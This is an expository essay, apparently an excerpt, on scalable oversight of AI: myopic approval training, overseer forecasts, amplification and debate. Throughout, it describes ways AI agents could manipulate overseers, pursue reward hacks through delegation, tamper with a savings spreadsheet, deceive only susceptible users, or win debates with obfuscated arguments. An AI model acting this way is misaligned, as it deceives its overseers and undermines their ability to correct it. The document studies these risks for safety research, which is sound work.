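This treats all detail alike, but a forecast can describe every bolt in a rocket without including any persuasive prose. A program can calculate from the bolts alone whether the rocket reaches orbit, and it can't be persuaded to give a better verdict. The agent might still find and exploit an error in the program, which is a reason to check the program. The overseer also doesn't need to keep track of every bolt at once. The agent could first propose a complete design as a single step, and the overseer could have it checked and approve it. After that, he only has to see that each bolt matches the design.

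This separation fails for novels, sales pitches and political speeches because they work by affecting people's minds. Anyone judging a speech has to consider how it would affect an audience, and the overseer is much like that audience. Ngo's premise looks plausible for such work, but doubtful for a rocket.

The purchasing manager's case falls in between. He has to predict how the supplier will respond to the agent's later emails, so he must include those emails in his forecast. He can leave out the agent's later reports to him if he can work out the price without them. If he forecasts the price and ignores how satisfied he will feel when he reads the final report, he keeps a great deal of potentially manipulative material out of the forecast. The emails meant to charm the supplier are harder to leave out, and they might charm the manager as well.

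An overseer can also go wrong by forecasting his own later opinion. Let U₀ be the standards by which he judges outcomes before the agent starts, and U₁ the standards he will have after reading everything it produces. He can base his approval on either of two expected values:

- present standards: E[U₀(outcome)]
- later standards: E[U₁(outcome)]

An overseer who asks "Will I be pleased with this?" is estimating the second value, and any manipulation he correctly foresees will raise the score he gives. Filan gives a deliberately unrealistic example of this mistake. An AI system makes chemicals for a person to assess, and by chance it produces one that makes people slightly woozy and cheerful. The assessor foresees that he will take it, feel good and approve, so he approves now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions, even though nobody planned a manipulation, because each change looks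 good when he assesses it.

Lindner grants that the story works, but he thinks foreseeing a manipulation differs from undergoing it. If a simulator showed the assessor that he would take the chemical and then approve, the assessor would be more suspicious than if he had already taken it. A person who predicts "after 300 pages of this I'll want AI systems to run the government" has good grounds for distrusting those pages. With the numbers above, he can foresee the change from 60 to 80 and decide to score the book at 60. This works if the forecast only tells him that he will be convinced, but not if it includes the arguments and he finds them just as convincing now.

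Lindner agrees with Ngo that a policy which manipulates its overseer over many steps could score best even under myopic training. His main answer is that training is much less likely to find such a policy, because it would have to get there by small changes that each win more approval. He thinks Ngo's argument starts with an agent that already plans far ahead and wants to mislead its overseer. This fairly describes the novelist, which has a complete propaganda novel in mind before it writes a word. The chemicals example shows that a gradual route exists, and the two researchers disagree largely about how common such routes are.

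In the novel example, it is also unclear how anyone could predict hundreds of paragraphs from one. Ngo suggests running another copy of a simulation to see what the agent writes, and admits that this stretches the definition of myopic training. It would also give up most of MONA's protection. The overseer could instead forecast from experience. After reading fifty of the agent's books, an editor knows what usually follows a certain kind of opening. But if ten of those books contained propaganda that worked on him, his standards have already changed, and his forecasts of the next book will reflect that. Theorem 3.1 doesn't help him, because it covers the credit an action receives in training, not how much the overseer has changed since he started. Someone who hasn't read the earlier books could do the scoring instead, but would forecast less accurately.

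### The overseer who sees the result but not the route

Detailed forecasts expose the overseer to manipulative content, but a forecast with too little detail can lead him to unknowingly approve a step toward a reward hack. Filan describes three overseers who judge the same first step of a reward hack. One doesn't foresee the high reward, so he gives the step no extra approval. Another foresees both the reward and the bad way it will come about, so he disapproves. The third, who is the dangerous one, foresees the reward but not the bad way it will come about, so he approves the step without knowing that the reward comes from a hack.

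In Filan's example, an agent sets up an unusual corporate structure. The overseer works out that the structure will make a large profit, but doesn't notice that the profit will come from something underhand. An agent might also hand the work to another program, company or person. The overseer can check that this delegate is working towards the stated goal, and predict that it will succeed, without knowing how. Filan remarks that a ban on delegation would be hard to enforce, because even talking to a friend can be a way of getting something done.

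Lindner thinks overseers will more often be at one of the safe extremes. He finds it hard to imagine someone who predicts the future very well but fails to notice that the path to it is bad. He agrees that prediction markets are an exception. He also accepts that approving a delegate for its stated goal amounts to approving of everything that achieves the goal, and says his team has no general answer to this.

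The exception may be broad. An overseer who relies on forecasting models trained on past results often receives little more than a number. The forecasters in the experiments on machine-learning research were useful because they predicted results that human experts couldn't, and an expert who can't predict a result will probably struggle to see how it comes about. As forecasting tools improve faster than people's understanding of the forecasts, more overseers will know what result to expect without knowing what produces it.

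### Forecasts that keep the overseer at a distance

If the manipulation depends on the wording, the overseer could work from a summary. Someone else, or a program, would predict the rest of the novel and tell him the plot, the likely sales and anything he might object to. He would then learn, without reading the argument, that the last third argues for giving AI systems political power. In the invented example, he needs a summary that brings q below a half and still lets him tell a book worth 60 from one worth 70.

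If the overseer reads a summary instead of the book, the risk of manipulation shifts to the summariser. A summariser who predicts the whole book in detail is as exposed to its propaganda as the overseer would have been, and if it persuades him, he may leave it out or describe it favourably. A shorter summary also leaves the overseer closer to knowing only the result, such as a sales figure. A useful summary has to explain how the result comes about, which takes more words than reporting the figure and requires the overseer to trust the summariser more.

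Several forecasters working separately would help if different things swayed them. Suppose five people each predict the rest of the book, each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being swayed, and the overseer follows the majority. The propaganda then sways the majority about 16 per cent of the time. But if each person's chance is 60 per cent, the majority is swayed about 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one person. The forecasters' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. The researchers who failed to predict experimental results tended to make the same mistakes, and a book that persuades one educated reader will often persuade the next. The overseer could instead follow the most sceptical of the five. This lowers the risk considerably, but it also lets a single forecaster who fails to understand a good idea block it.

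The overseer could also judge an action by whether it looks like sound work, without forecasting the agent's later outputs. The test grader in the coding experiment did roughly this. The agent then has no forecast to manipulate, although it can still mislead the overseer about the action being judged. But an overseer like this can't teach new strategies, which was Ngo's objection to approval based on habit. This limitation mattered little in the coding experiment because Gemini could already program.

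Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to Ngo in 2020 that a dangerous policy would need many separate approval judgements to fit together. If an overseer scores each action by whether he thinks it will lead to a fun day, he might be fooled about one action, but a plan to gain power over him would work only if he were fooled repeatedly. Ngo replied that the judgements are linked because the overseer scores every action by the same forecast of where things are heading, so one mistaken forecast can raise the scores of all the steps that lead there. Turner also pointed out that manipulating an overseer differs from seeking power, and Ngo answered as he had in his berry example.

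Turner's point holds if the overseer judges each action on its own merits, and Ngo's holds if the overseer asks each time how the whole project will end. There is again a tradeoff between safety and capability. An overseer who uses the same detailed forecast throughout can guide the agent through a long plan, but can also repeat the same mistake at every step. If different people score different steps without seeing each other's forecasts, their scores regain some of the independence Turner described, but they may encourage steps from incompatible plans.

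### Evidence from training on human approval

Experiments have mostly tested manipulation within a single step. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to check each answer on a reading-comprehension task and a programming task. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

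In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who tested such a chatbot on a random sample of people would probably conclude that it was honest. For the same reason, a panel of overseers is less reassuring if the agent can tell which of them will score its next action.

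Both papers are from 2024 and used models that are now well out of date, but the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings showed the same pattern in 2025.

In all three experiments the rating came soon after the manipulation, so one-step training would have reinforced the manipulation much as ordinary RL did. The experiments are good evidence for the incentive that Theorem 3.1 leaves in place. They don't test Ngo's argument about forecasts, because none of the evaluators had to predict what the model would write next. Testing it would require an overseer who scores early steps by forecasting later ones, and researchers would need to control how detailed the forecasts are.

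The damage one-step manipulation can do depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are, and recent ones are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers compared AI systems with members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and competed for bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

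These results measure persuasive ability. They don't show that training on approval produced it, or that the systems said anything false. Changing someone's mind on a public issue, or getting a donation, is also different from convincing a purchasing manager who has a week, two analysts and the supplier's accounts. But the results weaken one natural argument for relying on human overseers, that an experienced professional will see through a sales pitch. An agent arguing for its own proposal may well be more persuasive than anyone the overseer has dealt with.

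Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how quickly AI systems produce large amounts of information. When they limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. An overseer could try similar limits, for example by accepting one page of argument per proposal and taking as long as he likes to check it. The experiments tested those limits in a contest between persuaders, so it is still unknown whether they would also make an overseer's approval more accurate. They could make it less accurate for the proposals he could gain most from, since an unfamiliar plan may take more than a page to explain.

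## Strengthening the overseer by amplification

In amplification, an overseer whose forecasts are too weak or too easily swayed gets help from copies of the agent being trained. If this works, the overseer remains more capable than the agent it scores. Shah relied on amplification and debate in his 2020 reply to Ngo.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how a human, H, and an agent, X, can build up to questions that neither could answer alone:

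1. The human receives a hard question and thinks of a smaller one that would help him answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. The human repeats this a few times, then uses the replies to write his own answer to the hard question.
3. Training adjusts X so that, given only the hard question, it produces what the human and the copies produced together.
4. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the cycle starts again with harder questions.

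At first X answers at random, so the human works alone and X learns to copy his simplest answers. He can then leave the simple questions to X and concentrate on combining its answers. The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X do only 10 per cent better together than one does alone, X can still learn from them.

The gains can compound quickly. Suppose the human always asks five smaller questions and training loses nothing. After one cycle, X is as good as one person working alone. After two, it matches a person with five such assistants, or six people in total. After three it matches 31 people, and after ten about 2.4 million.

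Christiano calls the idealised limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a human who can consult copies of himself, each of which can consult further copies, and so on without end. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger describes it as the point where training no longer changes the model, because the model already answers exactly as a human consulting it would. Reaching that point would take unlimited data, computing time and model size, so HCH is useful mainly for working out what the training is heading towards.

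### Judging a transport plan ten years ahead

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. It takes about ten years to see how well such a system works, so an agent that learned only from results would learn very slowly.

Suppose the choice is between a tram line and a bus network. The human asks which would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each. The copies that receive these questions can split them further. Usefulness depends on how many people will travel, which depends on current use, the trend, and the capacity of a few bottlenecks. Eventually one of the questions is how many people cross a certain bridge by bus on a weekday morning, which a copy can look up.

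The answers then go back up the tree. Say the copies estimate the tram's benefits at £900 million and its costs at £600 million, against £700 million and £450 million for the buses. The tram's net benefit is then £300 million, and the buses' is £250 million. But the copy that searched for risks has found a one-in-four chance that the tram's bridge will need £400 million of repairs. This lowers the tram's expected net benefit by £100 million to £200 million, which puts it below the buses. The human still has to decide, for example, how to weigh longer journeys for a few people against shorter ones for many. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements along with the forecasting.

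If another copy of the agent had proposed the tram, that copy would be scored that week, so this counts as myopic approval with far-sighted help. All the figures are still forecasts. Splitting the question brings more thought and more records to the answer, but nobody in the tree knows how people in the city will travel in ten years.

### An agent that beats the human but not the team

Shah claims that the agent becomes superhuman without ever overtaking its overseer, because the overseer is now the whole team. The agent can do much better than the unaided human, which was standard (a). Standard (b), what the overseer can recognise as good, still limits the agent, but that limit rises with each cycle because better copies of the agent make a better team.

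In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the team it learned from, as expected of a copy. But Hubinger thinks the agent could become stronger than the team if it found a much more compact way of doing the same work, and that some such compression is needed to make the scheme practical. Shah doesn't count on this. He says developers who want an agent more powerful than its overseer are relying on it to generalise well from its training, and he wouldn't expect myopic training to improve generalisation much more than ordinary RL does.

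Even if the team is always better than the agent X, there is reason to deploy X because it is faster. The team needs a human, several copies of X and time to write everything up, while X answers straight away. A city might wait a month for a verdict on its trams, but a purchasing agent that sends 200 emails a day can't consult the team about each one. The human is too slow even during training, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the human would split questions and combine answers, and use it to generate most of the examples.

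### Copying the team's answer or winning its approval

The agent can learn from the team in two ways. For a question q, X(q) is the agent's answer and T(q) is the team's own answer.

- Imitation: make the distance between X(q) and T(q) as small as possible.
- Approval: make the team's rating of X(q) as high as possible.

Imitation and approval are both myopic, since they score one answer at a time. Under imitation, the team writes its own report on the trams, and a program measures how far the agent's report differs from it. Under approval, the team reads the agent's report and scores it directly.

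A system trained for the team's approval can propose ideas that the team would never have had, like the two-year offer, whereas an imitator can at best match the team.

But approval also rewards ideas that merely sound good. Hubinger points out that this is easy to notice if bad ideas fail quickly, but if they take a very long time to fail, training on approval can look much better than it is. If the overseer approved a bad ten-year transport plan, nobody would find out until the agent had learned from thousands of similar judgments.

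The two methods also approach different limits. Repeated imitation leads to HCH, which consists entirely of humans. Repeated approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model is trained to get approval from a human who is consulting an earlier model. Hubinger thinks it would be very hard to guarantee anything about that tree.

### Hubinger's answer to the manipulation argument

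Ngo had argued that an overseer who forecasts an agent's manipulative outputs in detail will be manipulated by his own forecast. Hubinger replied that this can't happen under imitation, because the overseer never considers how well the agent's action will work. The team decides what it would do itself, and the agent is penalized for doing anything else. For example, if an agent plans a novel full of propaganda and the team would have opened the book differently, the agent's opening paragraph gets a worse score, however persuasive the later chapters would be.

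The idea comes from a comparison with counterfactual oracles. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, such as whether a bank will fail this month. If customers read that it will, they may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true, so an oracle trained on its accuracy could learn to cause the events it predicts. The designers of a counterfactual oracle avoid this by hiding some of its answers from everyone, waiting to see what happens, and training it only on the hidden answers. Influencing readers therefore can't improve its training score.

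In imitative amplification, the team's own answer corresponds to the bank's fate in the earlier example. The team writes it without seeing the agent's answer, so the agent can't improve its score by influencing the team. Hubinger thinks the comparison fails if the overseer reads the agent's answer before scoring it. The humans could write their own answer first and then rate how close the agent came. In theory this still leads to HCH, but Hubinger is sceptical because reading the agent's answer could change how they rate it.

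The copies influence the team's answer because the team consults them. Hubinger notes that an agent that cared about its later scores might give the team simpler, less useful replies to make the team's answers easier to predict. One-step training doesn't reward this, because it scores each reply only on that reply's distance from the team's answer.

Ngo called Hubinger's point reasonable but kept his conclusion, because he doesn't expect imitative amplification to compete with other machine-learning techniques. Hubinger is more hopeful because the method amounts to language modelling, so it benefits from general progress there, and because he thinks language is rich enough for tasks that consist mostly of thinking. Shah questioned whether Hubinger had found an exception, since HCH presumably chooses its actions because it thinks they serve long-term goals. Imitation changes whose plans the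 overseer evaluates, but the overseer still needs just as much foresight.

Hubinger's defence also depends on how exact the imitation is. Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised this in a list of challenges to Christiano, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but argues that an imitation only good enough to pass human inspection could hide anything the inspector can't detect. He also thinks exact imitation is harder than superior performance. For example, a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

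Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hopes that a smarter overseer with some insight into the agent's reasoning could tell when the agent chose an action for a harmful side effect, and that other methods could find the situations where the agent would behave worst. This may be the right approach, but it has the overseer judging the agent's actions again, which pure imitation was supposed to avoid.

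### How mistakes spread through the tree

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubts that copying a far-sighted system one step at a time is safe merely because the copying is myopic. An agent that perfectly imitates ordinary RL does what ordinary RL does. He thinks myopic training is valuable only if small errors in the training signal can't cause huge errors in the outcome. In HCH, he worries about errors that spread, such as a wrong conclusion about human values that feeds into many of the answers above it, but not about errors that are independent from one answer to the next.

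In the transport example, suppose the tram's expected value is the sum of 25 estimates, each wrong by about £10 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about £50 million. If they all come from one mistaken belief, for example about how much people mind waiting, the total is off by about £250 million, five times the buses' lead. The 25 estimates come from copies of one agent, and those copies are likely to share its mistaken beliefs.

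When every part of an answer has to be right, even independent errors add up. If an answer needs three correct replies and each is correct 95 per cent of the time, the answer is right about 86 per cent of the time. An answer that depends on three answers of that kind is right about 63 per cent of the time. The human can slow this decline by checking replies. In one of the 2018 experiments, which involved finding the shortest route through a network, the program that split the questions checked whether the suggested next stop was adjacent to the starting point and rejected it if not. Forecasts about passengers in ten years offer fewer such checks.

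A mistake could also spread because it is persuasive. William Saunders, who worked on amplification, described the fear that a misleading argument or a threat might corrupt one member of the tree, who would then pass it on. One precaution is to let each member see only very short messages. Hubinger doubts that a tree restricted this way could do much, so the precaution may remove most of the ability that amplification was meant to add.

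### Whether long-term judgement can be split up

Yudkowsky imagined agents that know only arithmetic, are bright enough to learn algebra in a day, and stop working at the end of that day. His main challenge was to explain how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. They could blindly follow a cleverer program's instructions, but then none of them would understand what the whole process was doing or be able to steer it.

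Christiano replied that they disagreed about whether thinking can be decomposed, and that he would like to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. The calculus example is dated, because today's language models already know calculus, but the problem remains for any idea that takes longer to grasp than a single copy has to work on it. In the transport example, one person may need to think about the whole city at once to see that the tram would draw shoppers away from the streets whose taxes pay for it. If one copy estimates passengers and another estimates tax revenue, both may do their part well and nobody may ask whether the tram's passengers would change the tax revenue.

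Ought, a research organisation, called the idea factored cognition and tested it with people instead of AI copies. In one experiment, programmers took turns of about ten minutes on a puzzle, each starting from the code and notes the last one left. Teams solved some of the puzzles. This is a fair test of whether people can pass on their understanding of a problem, but it provides little evidence about long-term forecasts, because the answer to a programming puzzle can be checked immediately.

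The experiments by Christiano and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because they used five artificial tasks and a hand-written program in place of the human. One task gave the agent a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would be after a number of shuffles, such as 32. The program split this into two questions about 16 shuffles each. The agents learned almost as fast as others trained on the correct answers, and they needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting, while the others needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the training cycle can work when a good way of splitting the question is known. Christiano and colleagues say their results give no evidence about whether humans can split up interesting real problems.

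Some tasks may be impossible to split. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) suggests leaving such a task whole and asking specialists only to rule out answers in their own fields. An expert on bridges could reject a tram design without knowing which design is best. This gives the overseer weaker information, but nobody has to combine the parts.

Yudkowsky raised another objection that bears directly on forecasting, using the example of a network whose Go moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training another network to produce the improved moves immediately makes play faster, but can't take it past that point, because nothing in the process records who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like, but he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the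 questions we face.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is often cited as a success for this kind of cycle. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked, then trained the network to pick those moves directly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through 1,960 such cycles before it stopped improving, and suggests that language models might improve a great deal by the same method. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from who won each game, while iterated amplification has no outside score and has to rely on the human's sense of which answers are better.

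This could be a serious limit for long-term forecasts. A tree of copies can look up records of past results, which are what helped the model trained to predict AI research. If no such records exist, the tree can only do more reasoning.

### Whether each cycle loses ability

The agent improves from one cycle to the next only if teamwork adds more ability than training loses. Suppose a team of copies is 10 per cent more capable than a single copy, and training preserves 95 per cent of the team's ability. Each cycle then multiplies the agent's ability by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and after 20 cycles its ability is 2.4 times the original level. If training preserves only 90 per cent, the multiplier is 0.99 and the agent gets slightly worse with each cycle.

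The loss is likely to grow as the team becomes more capable than the agent. According to a summary of emails between Christiano, Hubinger, Saunders and others, Christiano thought imitation would run into trouble once the team could do things the agent couldn't reproduce. Someone who copies a grandmaster's chess and gets nine moves in ten right may still lose every game on the tenth, and would do better to play the best moves he understands. Training on approval encourages the agent to give the best answer it can, even if the team would have given a different one. According to the same summary, Christiano and Ought moved from imitation to approval.

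That weakens Hubinger's reply to Ngo in practice, because the version of amplification that avoids the manipulation argument is the one its inventor moved away from. A commenter on Hubinger's case for imitation suspected that imitation can't solve many problems without a search for highly rated answers somewhere in the tree. One such problem might be finding better ways to split questions than people already use. That search would bring back the incentive to impress the rater.

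### Experiments with people and AI assistants

Recent experiments have tested the first half of the cycle, in which a human judges with an AI system's help, but not the training that would follow. Older results were mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that people and AI together answered questions better than either did alone, but adds that other researchers found that the benefit depended heavily on the task.

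In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. The AI checker split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker 60.5 per cent. Giving people only those sentences and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Also showing people the evidence the checker had found raised it to 91.3 per cent.

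The kind of help made a large difference. People relied too much on the checker when they saw its verdict and confidence, whereas search results and quotations alone helped them when the checker was right without hurting them when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. In the transport example, this would favour asking the copies for passenger counts and repair records rather than their opinion of the tram. As people got better at the task, even the plain evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

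A larger experiment came closer to amplification, but its results were less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including some on spotting deception and unsafe plans. In one condition, a Gemini model split each question into parts, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the human. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with it.

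| Accuracy of the human groups | Without help | With the question split by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans that they should have rejected | 89.7% | 84.9% |

Help raised the groups' overall accuracy slightly but made them worse on the questions Gemini got wrong, which matter most to an overseer. Out of every 1,000 questions, the unaided groups correctly answered about 132 that Gemini got wrong, but with help they correctly answered only about 80. An overseer who approves whatever the agent outputs adds nothing to its training, even if his average accuracy has gone up. This drop also makes Demski's worry more pressing, because the assistant's mistakes spread to the one member of the team who might have caught them.

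The experiment doesn't show that splitting questions was the cause. Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison between conditions isn't a causal estimate, and the results varied widely. On a set of questions about bias and fairness, help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The division of labour also differed from Christiano's, since the AI chose how to split the question and usually answered the parts too. On questions about different cultures, it answered 96 per cent of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work. In Christiano's scheme, the human decides what to ask and how to combine the replies, which may keep more of the human's judgement independent. But Christiano expects to delegate even those jobs as the copies improve, which would leave the overseer in much the same position as the people in this experiment.

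## Strengthening the overseer by debate

An overseer with one AI assistant tends to accept its mistakes, as people often did in the 2026 experiment on splitting questions. Debate gives him a second AI system, which earns its reward by exposing what the first got wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game for two AI systems, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

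1. Alice and Bob see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave more true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the last one, so the judge follows a single line of argument and never has to compare every beach and air fare. The debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

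### A debate about the next action

Irving and colleagues suggest one debate per action for an agent that acts in the world. Suppose Alice proposes asking the supplier for the usual volume discount, and Bob proposes the two-year offer. Bob argues that the supplier badly wants guaranteed orders. Alice replies that the company may not need the parts in the second year, and Bob points to a production plan that includes them. The purchasing manager picks Bob's proposal, and training rewards it that morning. The price the supplier agrees to six weeks later does not affect either debater's score.

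Debate is therefore myopic, because the debaters gain only by winning the argument. The approval for an action could simply be the chance that its defender wins:

M(s, a) = P(the judge prefers the debater who proposes a in state s)

After training, the agent can give its answer without a debate. During training, a model that has learned to predict the judge's verdicts can decide most of the debates to save the judge time.

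Shah, replying to Ngo in 2020, treated the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater. The manager might not have known about the production plan, but with Bob's help he can recognise a good action he would otherwise have missed.

A verdict only ranks two actions, but in Christiano's bridge example, an agent unsure of its overseer's opinion also needs to know how much is at stake. Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge score each side between −1 and 1, but for a different reason. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind may gamble on a misleading argument, as a losing Go player starts a risky fight. Graded scores would discourage this, but they require more of the judge.

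Debate also addresses manipulation that one-step training leaves in place. If Alice attaches a note falsely claiming that the supplier is desperate for business, Bob can win by producing evidence that its order book is full. The manager doesn't have to spot the lie himself, but this works only if Bob finds the evidence and the manager believes him over Alice. Irving and colleagues admit that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they worry that rewarding the two systems for cooperating would be worse, because both could then tell the same lie.

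### How far a limited judge can see

Irving and colleagues use a result from computer science to show how much an opponent could add. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question q, the possibilities are:

- H(q): the judge answers alone.
- ∃x H(q, x): one agent looks for an answer x that the judge will accept.
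- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): Alice looks for a statement x that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another symbol and, as far as computer scientists know, lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A single agent whose answers the judge checks covers only the class NP, and Irving and colleagues liken this setup to ordinary RL.

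A dispute about invoices shows how debate strengthens the overseer. Suppose Alice states the total of 1,024 invoices and a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, either at least one subtotal is wrong or the subtotals don't add up to the total. Bob points to a wrong subtotal, Alice splits it again, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single invoice, which the manager reads. He settles a question about 1,024 invoices with ten additions and one document. If Alice's total was right, Bob never has a wrong subtotal to point to. Irving and colleagues use the same method for counting prime numbers.

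The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also questions whether the result carries over to human oversight, and argues that research on the subject should focus on learning.

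### Why a forecast is not a proof

The invoice debate ends with a document that already exists. If Alice and Bob disagree about what the company will spend next year, they can split the year into halves, months and weeks, but they end up arguing about an invoice that nobody has written yet. Irving and colleagues remark that there is no use debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Forecasts have a similar problem, because the outcome hasn't happened when the debate takes place.

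Debate also works less well when outcomes depend on chance, because a story can be very unlikely even when each step in it is plausible. Suppose a negotiation has ten exchanges, and in each one the supplier has an independent 30 per cent chance of giving ground. Alice describes a future in which it gives ground all ten times and the price halves. The chance of this is about 6 in a million. Bob can challenge any one exchange, but a 30 per cent chance is plausible, so the challenge fails. He could answer with an equally plausible story in which the price rises, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues leave open how to debate such processes naturally.

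The debaters can still argue about probabilities. If 14 of 40 similar suppliers accepted a two-year offer, Bob can cite the records and the manager can check them. Debate may therefore correct errors that come from overlooked evidence or bad reasoning, but it can't supply facts that neither debater has, such as that a new competitor is about to enter the market.

Irving and colleagues come close to answering Ngo's challenge about training a superhuman Go player. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, but another copy of the program can show a countermove, and the two can continue until the game ends and the novice counts the score. The whole game serves as an argument about the first move. Nobody has to play that move on the real board until the argument is over, so the outcome the novice judges is an imagined one. This works because the rules of Go determine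 exactly what follows each move, whereas no such rules determine how a supplier will respond.

Ngo expected that a judge in a debate over which action to take would benefit greatly from referring to later outcomes. Outcomes probably would make the judge more accurate, since the manager knows the price after six weeks. But waiting for them turns the debate into semi-myopic training, and an agent that has edited the savings spreadsheet can cite the inflated savings as evidence in its favour. An opponent might expose the edit, so waiting would be less dangerous than for a manager working alone, but the agent would again have an incentive to tamper with the outcome. The debaters can more safely cite the results of past contracts when arguing about a new one, provided that those results no longer affect the scores of the actions that produced them.

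### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate in 2020 with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words. One problem remained, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looked reasonable. The honest debater knew some step had to be wrong, but couldn't tell which. The researchers constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

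Suppose Alice defends a purchasing plan with 100 steps, one of them false, and the manager has time to check five. If Bob can only guess where the flaw is, the manager will find it 5 per cent of the time. Bob can insist that the plan has a flaw, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound 100-step plan, and the manager would see nearly the same thing in both cases.

Bob can face this problem even when he is careful. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves to both debaters that the number isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob would have to factor the number to find the interval where her claim is false, and encryption systems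 depend on that being hard. The complexity theorem avoids this difficulty only by giving Bob unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate with realistic debaters can support only arguments that are short enough to check in full, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. They also thought that experts often know things they can't justify in steps a layperson could follow. A buyer with 30 years' experience may be rightly confident that a deal will go wrong because it resembles others that did, but unable to name the clause that will cause the trouble. Much long-term judgement is probably like this. Amplification has the same weakness, since it may split a question into parts that the assistants can't answer.

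*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge, which loses most of the saving that made the invoice debate attractive.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

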